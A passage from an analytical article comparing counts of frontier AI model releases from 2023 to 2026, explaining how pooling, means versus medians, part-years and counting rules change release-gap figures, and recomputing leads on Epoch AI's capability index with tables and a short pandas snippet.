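| ARK | five in the US | frontier models | 2023 to early 2026 | Artificial Analysis | median gap of 37.5, 13.5, 17, then 11 days |
| Segreto | seven | flagship text and reasoning models, same-day families once | 14 Mar 2023 to 16 Jul 2026 | announcements, LLM Gateway | mean gap of 38, 29, 14, then 8 days |
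| Keenable | ten | public frontier language models | 2023 to Jul 2026 | Baykar's tracker | one every 17.4, 6.6, 4.3, then 3.9 days |
| SwiftAlerts | five | flagships and major versions | Jan 2023 to Jun 2026 | its own notes | 44 releases; two companies accelerating |
| 新智元 | Anthropic and OpenAI | flagships | 1 Jan to 22 Sep 2026 | not given | one every 19 days |
| 财闻, from Nikkei | US and Chinese | new models | since Apr 2026 | not given | average of 44 days |
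| Berjikly | three | major releases | 2023 and mid-2026 | not given | average gap of 51, then 15 days |
| Tunguz | major developers | new models | Nov 2025 to Aug 2026 | Artificial Analysis | about 20 a month |
| LMMarketCap | all | every listed model | Dec 2025 to Oct 2026 | not given | 10 to 59 a month |
| *Beyond Passing Tests* | frontier and major open-weight developers | general, reasoning and code models | Jan 2025 to Oct 2026 | developers' documents | 338 rows, about 15 a month |

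### What pooling does

Suppose five companies each release a model every 60 days. Together they release five models in 60 days, so the average pooled gap is 12 days. Release rates add up, which gives a general formula:

1 / pooled gap = 1 / gap of company A + 1 / gap of company B + …

If five more companies with the same schedule join the list, the pooled gap falls to 6 days, even though no company is releasing models more often. Adding any company shortens the gap. One that releases a single model a year would reduce the original gap from 12 days to 11.6.

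新智元's six-day average combines flagship releases from twelve companies, none of which came near releasing one every six days on its own. The ten Chinese companies together released one about every nine and a half days.

Segreto warns about this and calls the industry-wide figure "largely a composition effect", meaning it reflects how many companies are on the list. This is true of the figure's level, but Segreto's own figures for single companies show that it doesn't explain the fall since 2024 well. The fourth column below pools Anthropic and OpenAI using the formula above.

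| Mean gap in days | Anthropic | OpenAI | The two pooled | All seven companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 116 | 103 | 55 | 29 |
| 2025 | 55 | 52 | 27 | 14 |
| 2026, to 16 July | 29 | 35 | 16 | 8 |

The gap between releases fell about 3.4-fold for the two companies and about 3.6-fold for all seven. The two companies made up about half of all releases in each period, a share that would have shrunk if new entrants had caused most of the speed-up.

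### Agreement since 2023, disagreement from year to year

Five of the counts have a figure for both 2023 and 2026. The number of days between releases differs from count to count, but how much it has shrunk is surprisingly similar.

| Count | 2023 | 2026 | Times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation reported by 新智元 | 73 days | 18 days | 4.1 |
| Berjikly | 51 days | 15 days | 3.4 |
| Segreto | 38 days | 8 days | 4.8 |
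| ARK (medians) | 37.5 days | 11 days | 3.4 |
| Keenable | 17.4 days | 3.9 days | 4.5 |

Across lists of quite different lengths, releases come roughly three and a half to five times as often as in 2023. This is weaker evidence than five independent counts would be, because the same companies dominate most of the lists, and a change in how OpenAI or Anthropic numbers its updates can affect every count that includes point releases.

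Over shorter periods, the sources disagree even on whether releases are becoming more frequent. Between 2024 and 2025, Segreto's mean gap between releases halved and Keenable's fell by a third, but ARK's median rose from 13.5 to 17 days. Tunguz found a steady rate of about 20 models a month from November 2025 to August 2026, while Segreto found that the gap fell from 14 days to 8 over much of the same period. Tunguz's count is far broader, and the smaller models in it could hide a rise in flagship releases.

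### Why means and medians differ

The mean gap depends only on the length of the period and the number of releases, while the median also depends on how the releases are spaced. If the five companies with 60-day schedules spread their launches evenly, every pooled gap is 12 days, so the mean and median are both 12. If they all launch on the same day, the gaps are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60 days, so the mean is still 12 but the median is zero.

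ARK's median could therefore have risen in 2025 without a fall in the number of releases, if companies spaced them more evenly. ARK's 17 days and Segreto's 14 for that year are also further apart than they look, because a median of 17 days corresponds to a mean of about 25 if releases are timed randomly.

### Small samples and part-years

ARK has only two xAI releases in most years, so any "typical" gap for xAI within those years is a single measurement. That gap can change a lot depending on which release date is used. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 142 days after Grok 3's public launch in February but 91 days after its API release.

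SwiftAlerts has the same difficulty with annual rates. It finds that Anthropic roughly tripled its rate, to six releases a year. Suppose the rise was from two to six. If eight releases fell at random over two years at a constant underlying rate, six or more would land in the second year about 14% of the time. For a rise from two to five, which is close to OpenAI's, the figure is 23%. Companies plan their launches, so chance probably plays a smaller role than this, but neither rise is strong evidence by itself. Segreto's doubling from 12 pooled releases in 2024 to 24 in 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, since the same calculation gives about 3%.

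Comparing incomplete periods with complete ones causes more obvious mistakes. Keenable has 84 releases for 2025 and 55 for 2026, but its 2026 data end on 31 July. At the same pace, the full year would have about 94, more than in 2025. LMMarketCap's monthly table has 34 models for October 2026 and 8 for November, but the November count covers only six days, which is a rate of 40 a month.

The end date can also affect the rate. Segreto's list stops on 16 July 2026, the day Kimi K3 launched and the end of an unusually busy fortnight. It includes 23 releases from 2026, or one every 8.6 days. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 are almost certainly among them. If so, stopping on 7 July, before those three came out, would have given one every 9.4 days.

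LMMarketCap also gives an average of 11.2 models a month beside a table whose twelve figures average almost 26. The lower number probably covers its whole history, since 470 models at 11.2 a month would take about three and a half years. Its counts are also inflated, because some entries repeat the same model or launch. Of the 37 newest entries on 6 November, six repeat another entry as a free version, a batch-priced version or a "latest" alias. All four OpenAI entries in that month belong to one launch, GPT-6.1 Terra.

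LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* puts the average gap between releases over 180 days at 4 days for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 10 for Google. But OpenAI's 32 entries in that period work out to one every 5.6 days. The tracker's figure is probably lower because it covers only the time from the first release in the period to the last, leaving out the days before and after.

Forecasts based on these gaps have all the same problems. Segreto extends the trend to one frontier release a day around 2029 or 2030 for the industry, and 2031 for Anthropic alone, but doubts that the halving can continue. Part of the recent speed-up came from companies switching to smaller updates, a switch they can make only once. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, expects a model a day by early 2027, according to 新智元. By LMMarketCap's definition, the industry had already passed that rate in April 2026,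 with 36 models in 30 days.

### SwiftAlerts' rule and the models it counts

SwiftAlerts counts a "distinct, publicly available frontier or flagship model or major version bump" and excludes point releases to avoid rewarding version-number inflation. It concedes that others would set the cutoff differently, which it expects would make the counts "shift a little."

The models SwiftAlerts names do not fit the rule, since they include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5, all of which are point releases on any ordinary reading. These are not rare exceptions. SwiftAlerts counts seven Meta releases from "Llama 1 through 4", a range with only four whole versions, and adding Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 gives seven.

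The next table applies the rule strictly, counting only whole version numbers and new model names. It includes Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark, which SwiftAlerts appears to have missed.

| Company | SwiftAlerts' count | Strict count | Models in the strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 5 | Claude 1, 2, 3 and 4, Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 |
| Google | 8 | 3 | Gemini 1, 2 and 3 |
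| Meta | 7 | 5 | Llama 1, 2, 3 and 4, Muse Spark |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 4 | V2, V3, R1, V4 |
| Total | 44 | 22 | |

The strict rule halves the total and removes the main finding. In the year to June 2026, each of the five companies released one qualifying model. In the year before, OpenAI and DeepSeek released two each and the others one each, so none of the five sped up.

Anthropic and OpenAI release models more often than they used to, but the releases SwiftAlerts cites as evidence of acceleration are the kind it set out to exclude. SwiftAlerts would support its conclusion more honestly by counting every numbered version from every company.

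According to SwiftAlerts, a faster release cadence is consistent with AI helping to build AI, but equally consistent with more money, better management or a decision to ship more often.

新智元 makes the causal claim more confidently, but its evidence for Anthropic's speed-up is weaker than it seems. It reports that the company's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. The three models it lists in support, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, came out 57 and then 60 days apart, so other Anthropic models must account for the shorter average.

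### Google and Meta

Google's trend depends almost entirely on which of its models are counted. SwiftAlerts finds that its release rate was nearly flat through 2025, then rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. Segreto finds that the gap between its releases widened in 2026. LMMarketCap labelled Google "Accelerating" in November, with three models a month compared with a long-run average of 1.5.

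Epoch AI lists four Google language models between February and May 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3 March, the downloadable Gemma 4 on 2 April and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash is 89 days, but the average gap between releases is 30 days if Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 are also counted. Google released two more models on 21 July, five days after Segreto's list ends.

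The disagreement over Meta, by contrast, looks like an oversight. SwiftAlerts gives Meta a rate of zero, and according to Segreto it has gone "fifteen months and counting" without a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, which Artificial Analysis covered under the headline "Meta is back in the AI race". Meta then released an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July, a week before Segreto's cut-off.

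A rule that counts only record-setting models would correctly exclude Muse Spark, which scored six points below the best model on Epoch AI's index at the time. But SwiftAlerts and Segreto both count flagships, and Muse Spark was Meta's top model, scoring almost 20 points above Llama 4 Maverick. They may have omitted it because they were looking for a model called Llama. The omission makes Meta appear to have stopped releasing flagships, when it resumed after a one-year pause.

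LMMarketCap lists Meta's older models under "Meta" and its newer ones under "meta", and labels both "Decelerating". If Llama 4 is the last model under "Meta", the two entries together have 17 models over at least 19 months, or fewer than one a month. Seven of those came out in the last 90 days, so the correct label would be "Accelerating".

### How long a model stays in first place

Epoch AI measures the pace of frontier progress by how long each record-setting model led its index. The median lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported Epoch AI's results.

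Recalculating the leads from the dates and scores in Epoch AI's later table gives sixteen that began after GPT-4's and had ended by June 2026, with a median length of 48 days and a mean of 52. Including GPT-4's lead raises the mean to 70 days but the median only to 49, which is a good reason to prefer the median here.

GPT-4's long lead depends on very small differences in score. Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, fell 0.2 points short of GPT-4, so a slight revision of the index could end GPT-4's lead after 237 days. The date error for Claude 3 Opus matters less, since its actual release date, 4 March 2024, gives a lead of 356 days.

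Epoch AI also says that no later model led for 100 days, but this depends on when o1's lead starts. The lead lasted 98 days counting from 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released the version that Epoch AI tested, and 110 days counting from 5 December, Epoch AI's publication date for o1.

Epoch AI notes that some leads would lengthen "moderately" if it required a statistically significant gain. Requiring a gain of two points doubles the median lead. Treating successive models from one company as a single lead also makes leads considerably longer.

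| What ends a lead | GPT-4's lead | Longest lead since | Median lead since |
|---|---|---|---|
| any higher score | 352 days | 98 days (o1) | 48 days |
| a score at least two points higher | 426 days | 122 days (GPT-4o) | 100 days |
| a higher score from another company | 352 days | 216 days (OpenAI) | 78 days |

The Decoder wrote that the lead had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4. In Epoch AI's later table, eight of the 17 changes are OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models. OpenAI led without interruption from 16 April to 18 November 2025, with four of its models holding first place at different times. The last row of the table is useful for estimating how quickly rivals catch up, and the other rows for estimating how soon a better model will be available.

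Revisions to the index can add a leader retroactively. When Epoch AI first published these figures, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. By September 2026, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points in the revised scores, so GPT-5.5 Pro's lead was now counted as ending on 9 June, after 47 days. In Epoch AI's September ranking, Fable 5 then led for 84 days, until Anthropic released a better model on 1 September. That model led for two days before GPT-6 Astra passed it. Adding both leads leaves the median at 48 days. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data.

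Keenable took a list of 27 benchmark leaders from the website temperature2.com and, at several dates, averaged the last five gaps between successive leaders. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same calculation on Epoch AI's scores gives 58, 48 and 41 days. Both indexes show leaders changing faster than in 2024, but the change is smaller and steadier on Epoch AI's.

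Smith (2026), in *AI models are losing their crown after just 35 days*, reports an analysis by LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The average top-ranked model keeps first place for about 35 days, drops out of the top five within five months and leaves the top ten after about seven months. Because the 35-day figure is a mean, the most comparable figure from Epoch AI's index is the mean of 52 days, not the seven-week median.

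## One year of releases counted under different rules

The effect of the counting rule alone can be measured by applying several rules to one table, since published release counts also differ in their companies, periods and dates. Epoch AI's table of capability scores from 1 September 2026 has 75 models released between 14 August 2025 and 13 August 2026. All 75 count if every scored model is a release, but only 7 count if a model has to set a record. The median gap between release days is 5 days under the first rule and 44.5 days under the second.

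### How a model gets a score and a row

The ECI currently draws on 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. No model needs results on all of them. The index uses item response theory, the same method as Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, with an extra number for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

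expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model five points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 74% on ARC-AGI, an abstract-reasoning test with a slope of 0.21, but only about 60% on WeirdML, a coding test with a slope of 0.08. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Three rules decide which models get a row:

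- A model needs at least four benchmark scores.
- Epoch AI takes a model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the effort level or hosting company, and merges results only if the name and release day are both the same.
- Models from before 2023 are left out.

The merging rule works fairly well for counting releases. Claude Fable 5 has one row, regardless of how many effort levels Epoch AI tested. The three versions of GPT-4o have one row each because OpenAI released them on different days. Models in the same family have separate rows even if they came out on the same day, so GPT-5.6 has three. A Pro version also gets its own row.

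The four-score rule leaves some models without a score. A mid-2026 copy of Epoch AI's data has none for GPT-5-Codex or the April preview of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a cybersecurity score but no general one. That version might well have set a record in April 2026, but this count can't include it.

The September table also lacks at least two models that had scores in the mid-2026 copy, DeepSeek-V3.1 of 21 August 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 update of 5 September. Both scored too low to affect any count of leading models, but their absence is part of why the first row in the chosen year is dated 19 September. A newer download may lack other rows, because Epoch AI now requires four scores between 10% and 90%.

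### The count, step by step

The year ends on 13 August 2026 because that is the last release date in the table. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each release day since the start of 2023, find the best score so far, including any model released that day.
2. Subtract each model's score from the best score on its release day.
3. Keep the models released from 14 August 2025 to 13 August 2026.
4. For the band rule, keep those no more than five points behind.
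5. Merge models with the same date and count the days between one date and the next.

In pandas, with the release date and score in columns called `date` and `eci`, this takes five lines:

```python
best = df.groupby('date')['eci'].max().cummax()
df['behind'] = df['date'].map(best) - df['eci']
year = df[df['date'].between('2025-08-14', '2026-08-13')]
days = year[year['behind'] <= 5]['date'].drop_duplicates().sort_values()
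print(len(days), days.diff().dt.days.median())
```

The output is 18 days, with a median gap of 12 days. For the record rule, `best[best > best.shift()]` lists every day on which the best score rose, and seven of those days fall within the year. The next table lists all 18 days so readers can check the count by hand.

| Release day | Models within five points | Best score so far | Days since previous |
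|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150.00 | – |
| 7 Oct | GPT-5 Pro (record) | 150.29 | 8 |
| 6 Nov | Kimi K2 Thinking | 150.29 | 30 |
| 13 Nov | GPT-5.1 | 150.29 | 7 |
| 18 Nov | Gemini 3 Pro (record) | 153.06 | 5 |
| 24 Nov | Claude Opus 4.5 | 153.06 | 6 |
| 11 Dec | GPT-5.2 Pro (record), GPT-5.2 | 155.07 | 17 |
| 17 Dec | Gemini 3 Flash | 155.07 | 6 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (record), Claude Opus 4.6 | 156.22 | 50 |
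| 17 Feb | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 | 156.22 | 12 |
| 19 Feb | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.22 | 2 |
| 5 Mar | GPT-5.4 Pro (record), GPT-5.4 | 158.55 | 14 |
| 16 Apr | Claude Opus 4.7 | 158.55 | 42 |
| 23 Apr | GPT-5.5 Pro (record), GPT-5.5 | 161.71 | 7 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 161.71 | 35 |
| 9 Jun | Claude Fable 5 (record) | 162.48 | 12 |
| 9 Jul | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra | 162.48 | 30 |
| 24 Jul | Claude Opus 5 | 162.48 | 15 |

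The compute rule doesn't work here because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the leading models. The flagship rule requires deciding what counts as a company's top model. One mechanical version counts a model if it beats everything its company released before, which gives six models for Anthropic, three for Google and five for OpenAI.

A band can also be a length of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets a one-year limit, so a model counts if it at least matched the best score from twelve months before its release.

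| What counts | Models | Release days | Median gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every scored model | 75 | 60 | 5 | 5.6 |
| at most a year behind the best | 69 | 55 | 5 | 6.1 |
| within six points | 29 | 22 | 10 | 15.6 |
| within five points | 24 | 18 | 12 | 17.5 |
| within four points | 21 | 16 | 14 | 19.9 |
| best so far from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | 14 | 13 | 15.5 | 26.5 |
| record | 7 | 7 | 44.5 | 40.8 |

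The one-year band excludes only six of the 75 models, so it barely helps identify frontier releases. Because progress was so fast, at 14 points a year, a one-year band spans 14 points. At that rate, five points is about four months of progress.

The flagship count depends heavily on which companies are included, as do counts in the press. Adding xAI and Meta raises the count from 14 models to 20 and lowers the median gap from 15.5 days to 12.

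Estimates of technical progress seem less sensitive to such choices. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four versions of its data, including one with only record-setting models and one with the main numbered releases from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the four was included because more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster. The broad conclusions held in all four.

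### Models just outside the band

Several models missed the five-point band by margins too small to measure reliably. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, fell 0.01 points short. Kimi K3 fell 0.15 short, Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.36 and Grok 4 Fast 0.45. The 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the cutoff on its release day, 157.48, was close to the middle of that range.

Including DeepSeek's near miss wouldn't change the number of release days, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day. Including the other three would add one day each. Rounding every score to a whole number before applying the rule includes all four models and gives 21 days instead of 18. Someone who copied rounded scores from a chart would therefore get a different count from someone who downloaded the table, even though both used the same rule and data.

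Releases fall close to the cutoff at the other widths too. At a width of four points, Claude Opus 4.8 qualifies by 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses by 0.06. At six points, Meta's Muse Spark qualifies by 0.01.

Muse Spark's status also changed with a refit. Its score was 154.57 in the mid-2026 copy, inside the five-point band, and 152.56 in September, about a point outside it. Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight. This one was about two points, which is more than "slight" suggests but still within the uncertainty.

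How many models fall within the band also depends on how far ahead the leader is. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 158.55 on 5 March 2026, and none of the eight scored models released over the next 41 days came within five points of it. The table therefore shows a 42-day gap even though companies kept releasing models. Something similar may have happened in November. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166, Google's closest approach to the frontier since February. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A new model as good as Argon would then have been eight points behind.

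### Records that are too close to call

The record rule has no arbitrary width, but it treats a gain of 0.3 points the same as a gain of three. The last column of the next table gives a rough estimate of the chance that each record-setter was really better than the previous record-holder. The estimate assumes the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly normal.

| Record | Gain | 90% interval | Chance it was really better |
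|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.77 | 151.3–155.1 | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.01 | 153.0–157.2 | 88% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.15 | 153.7–159.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.33 | 156.1–161.2 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 159.0–164.9 | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | 159.3–165.8 | 61% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro passes 95%. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are only slightly above 50%, and both records become ties when rounded to whole numbers.

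The estimates may be too cautious, because two models that took many of the same tests share some errors, and these partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The September intervals come from refitting the index on 500 random resamples of the data. Epoch AI has since changed the method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison between models as one of the benefits. With the new method, a compiler could calculate how often one model scores higher than another across the plausible fits, and count a record only when that share is above, say, 90%.

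The last record of the year also depends on the fit of the index. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 was one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. The mid-2026 copy had GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead, so on its scores Claude Fable 5 sets no record and the median gap falls from 44.5 days to 42.

Leaving out Pro versions, on the ground that they are expensive settings few people use, removes only one of the seven record days, GPT-5 Pro's. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same days as their Pro versions, and each beats every earlier non-Pro model, so those days still count. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would each hold the record by less than 0.3 points.

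### Changing one date

GPT-5 Pro has two plausible release dates because it was available in ChatGPT about two months before it was available in the API. Epoch AI uses the later date, 7 October 2025. Using 7 August instead puts the release a week before the one-year period begins and changes every count.

| | GPT-5 Pro in October | GPT-5 Pro in August |
|---|---|---|
| Release days, every model | 60 | 59 |
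| Median gap | 5 | 4.5 |
| Release days, within five points | 18 | 17 |
| Median gap | 12 | 13 |
| Records | 7 | 6 |
| Median gap | 44.5 | 47 |

Removing a release has the largest effect for records, because one of seven is 14% of the data. Under the other two rules, removing a release joins two gaps into a longer one, but the median gap can still rise or fall, and it fell when every model was counted.

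The year's start date matters about as much. If the year ran from 7 August 2025 to 6 August 2026, it would include GPT-5, with GPT-5 Pro back in October. It would have eight records instead of seven, and 19 days instead of 18 under the five-point rule. Epoch AI's dating errors matter less. For example, correcting GPT-5 Pro's API date from 7 to 6 October changes the median gap between records by half a day.

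### Did releases become more frequent during the year?

Splitting the year in half gives opposite answers under different rules.

| | 14 Aug 2025 to 12 Feb 2026 | 13 Feb to 13 Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored models | 22 | 53 |
| Release days, every model | 19 | 41 |
| Release days, within five points | 9 | 9 |
| Records | 4 | 3 |

The number of scored models more than doubled, while the number of days with a model near the top stayed the same. Both could be true of the industry if more companies were releasing models somewhat behind the leaders while the leaders kept to their old pace. Meta had no scored model in the first half and three in the second.

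However, part of the increase probably comes from which models Epoch AI chose to test. Alibaba's count rose from one model to nine, but the first figure excludes Qwen3-Next, a September 2025 release that the mid-2026 copy lists without a score. The September table leaves out all models without scores, so the first-half count of 22 is too low by an unknown amount. The second half is also missing models, but the first half would have to be missing 31 more to close the gap.

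The five-point count is safer here because Epoch AI concentrates on models that might plausibly be at the frontier, so it is less likely to leave one of those without a score. Nine against nine is still a small sample, and it doesn't rule out a modest change in either direction.

### Are the releases clustered?

If releases fell independently at a steady average rate, short gaps would still occur quite often. The expected share of gaps of at most seven days is

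1 − e^(−7 / mean gap)

For the five-point band, the mean gap is 17.5 days, so the expected share of short gaps is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Chance alone would produce about 5.6 short gaps among the 17, and the actual number is six.

| What counts | Gaps | Gaps of at most 7 days | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| every scored model | 59 | 48 | 42.2 |
| within six points | 21 | 7 | 7.6 |
| within five points | 17 | 6 | 5.6 |
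| within four points | 15 | 4 | 4.5 |
| record | 6 | 0 | 0.9 |

Releases show no sign of clustering in any of the three bands. The busiest stretch of the year under the five-point rule was in November 2025, when Moonshot, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a model within 19 days. Random timing at the same average rate would produce about 1.3 runs that dense in a year.

The surplus for all models, 48 against an expected 42, is also weak evidence. Counting whole days makes the shortest possible gap one day, and a formula that allows for this raises the expected number to 44. The release rate also varied during the year. No scored model came out between 22 December and 27 January, and the second half of the year had twice as many release days as the first. Busy periods produce short gaps even if the releases within them are independent.

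The records are, if anything, more evenly spaced than chance would predict. The shortest gap between two of them is 23 days. If the first and last records were fixed and the other five fell at random between them, all six gaps would be at least that long only about 2% of the time. The 2% deserves some suspicion, because odd patterns are easy to find when the test is chosen after looking at the data. But the even spacing is plausible, because five of the seven records are OpenAI's, and a company that has just released its best model usually needs some weeks to make a better one.

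The check for clustering could easily miss moderate clustering because there are so few gaps. In the five-point band, at least ten of the 17 gaps would have to be short before chance became an unlikely explanation (about 2.5%). The result also depends on the seven-day cutoff. Two of the six short gaps are exactly seven days long, so a six-day cutoff would leave four short gaps, compared with 4.9 expected.

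Both of those gaps run from a Thursday to a Thursday. Ten of the 18 release days in the five-point band are Thursdays, and none is at a weekend. Because releases cluster on one day of the week, they aren't independent in the way the formula requires, though the clustering reflects marketing decisions more than competition.

Merging models by date hides another kind of clustering, because rivals sometimes release on the same day. This happened twice within the five-point band, with OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 February and Anthropic and xAI on 17 February. Chance would produce about one such coincidence every two years if every day were equally likely, and about one a year given the preference for Thursdays, so two is slightly high but not by enough to mean much. Counting each company's launch separately gives 20 launches and 19 gaps. Eight of those gaps are at most seven days, compared with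 6.8 expected.

Even strong clustering wouldn't show that companies react to one another. All six short gaps in the band separate launches by different companies, but most short gaps would do so anyway, because one company rarely releases two leading models in the same week. Companies could also react to one another and still produce a random-looking series, if some hurry to answer a launch while others wait for a quieter week.

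Release dates also come too late in the process to settle it. On 5 February, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have built a model in response to the other's launch that day, but either could have moved its date by a few days. Evidence of such a move would have to come from planned dates, staff accounts or announcements, which a table of scores doesn't include.

### 8 to 16 July 2026 again

Epoch AI's table lists eight models that five companies released on four of these nine days. Four of the companies are the ones Artificial Analysis counted in its July article. The fifth is Thinking Machines, which released Inkling and Inkling-Small.

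| Launch | Date | Highest ECI | Points behind Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 153.90 | 8.58 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 161.06 | 1.42 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 154.33 | 8.15 |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | 15 July | 150.17 | 12.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | 5.15 |

Counting every scored model gives five launches. A six-point band includes two, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and a five-point band includes only GPT-5.6. No launch counts under the record rule when the September scores are used.

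The band would have to be about 8.6 points wide to include all four of Artificial Analysis's launches. The same band then has to be applied to the whole year, which gives 37 release days, twice as many as the five-point band. Four launches in eight or nine days would be less remarkable under this definition, because a qualifying model would appear every nine days on average.

The zero depends on which version of Epoch AI's scores is used. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Fable 5 at 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On the scores available that month, OpenAI had set a record on 9 July. Epoch AI's later refit put Fable 5 back in front by 1.4 points, which removed OpenAI's record from the list.
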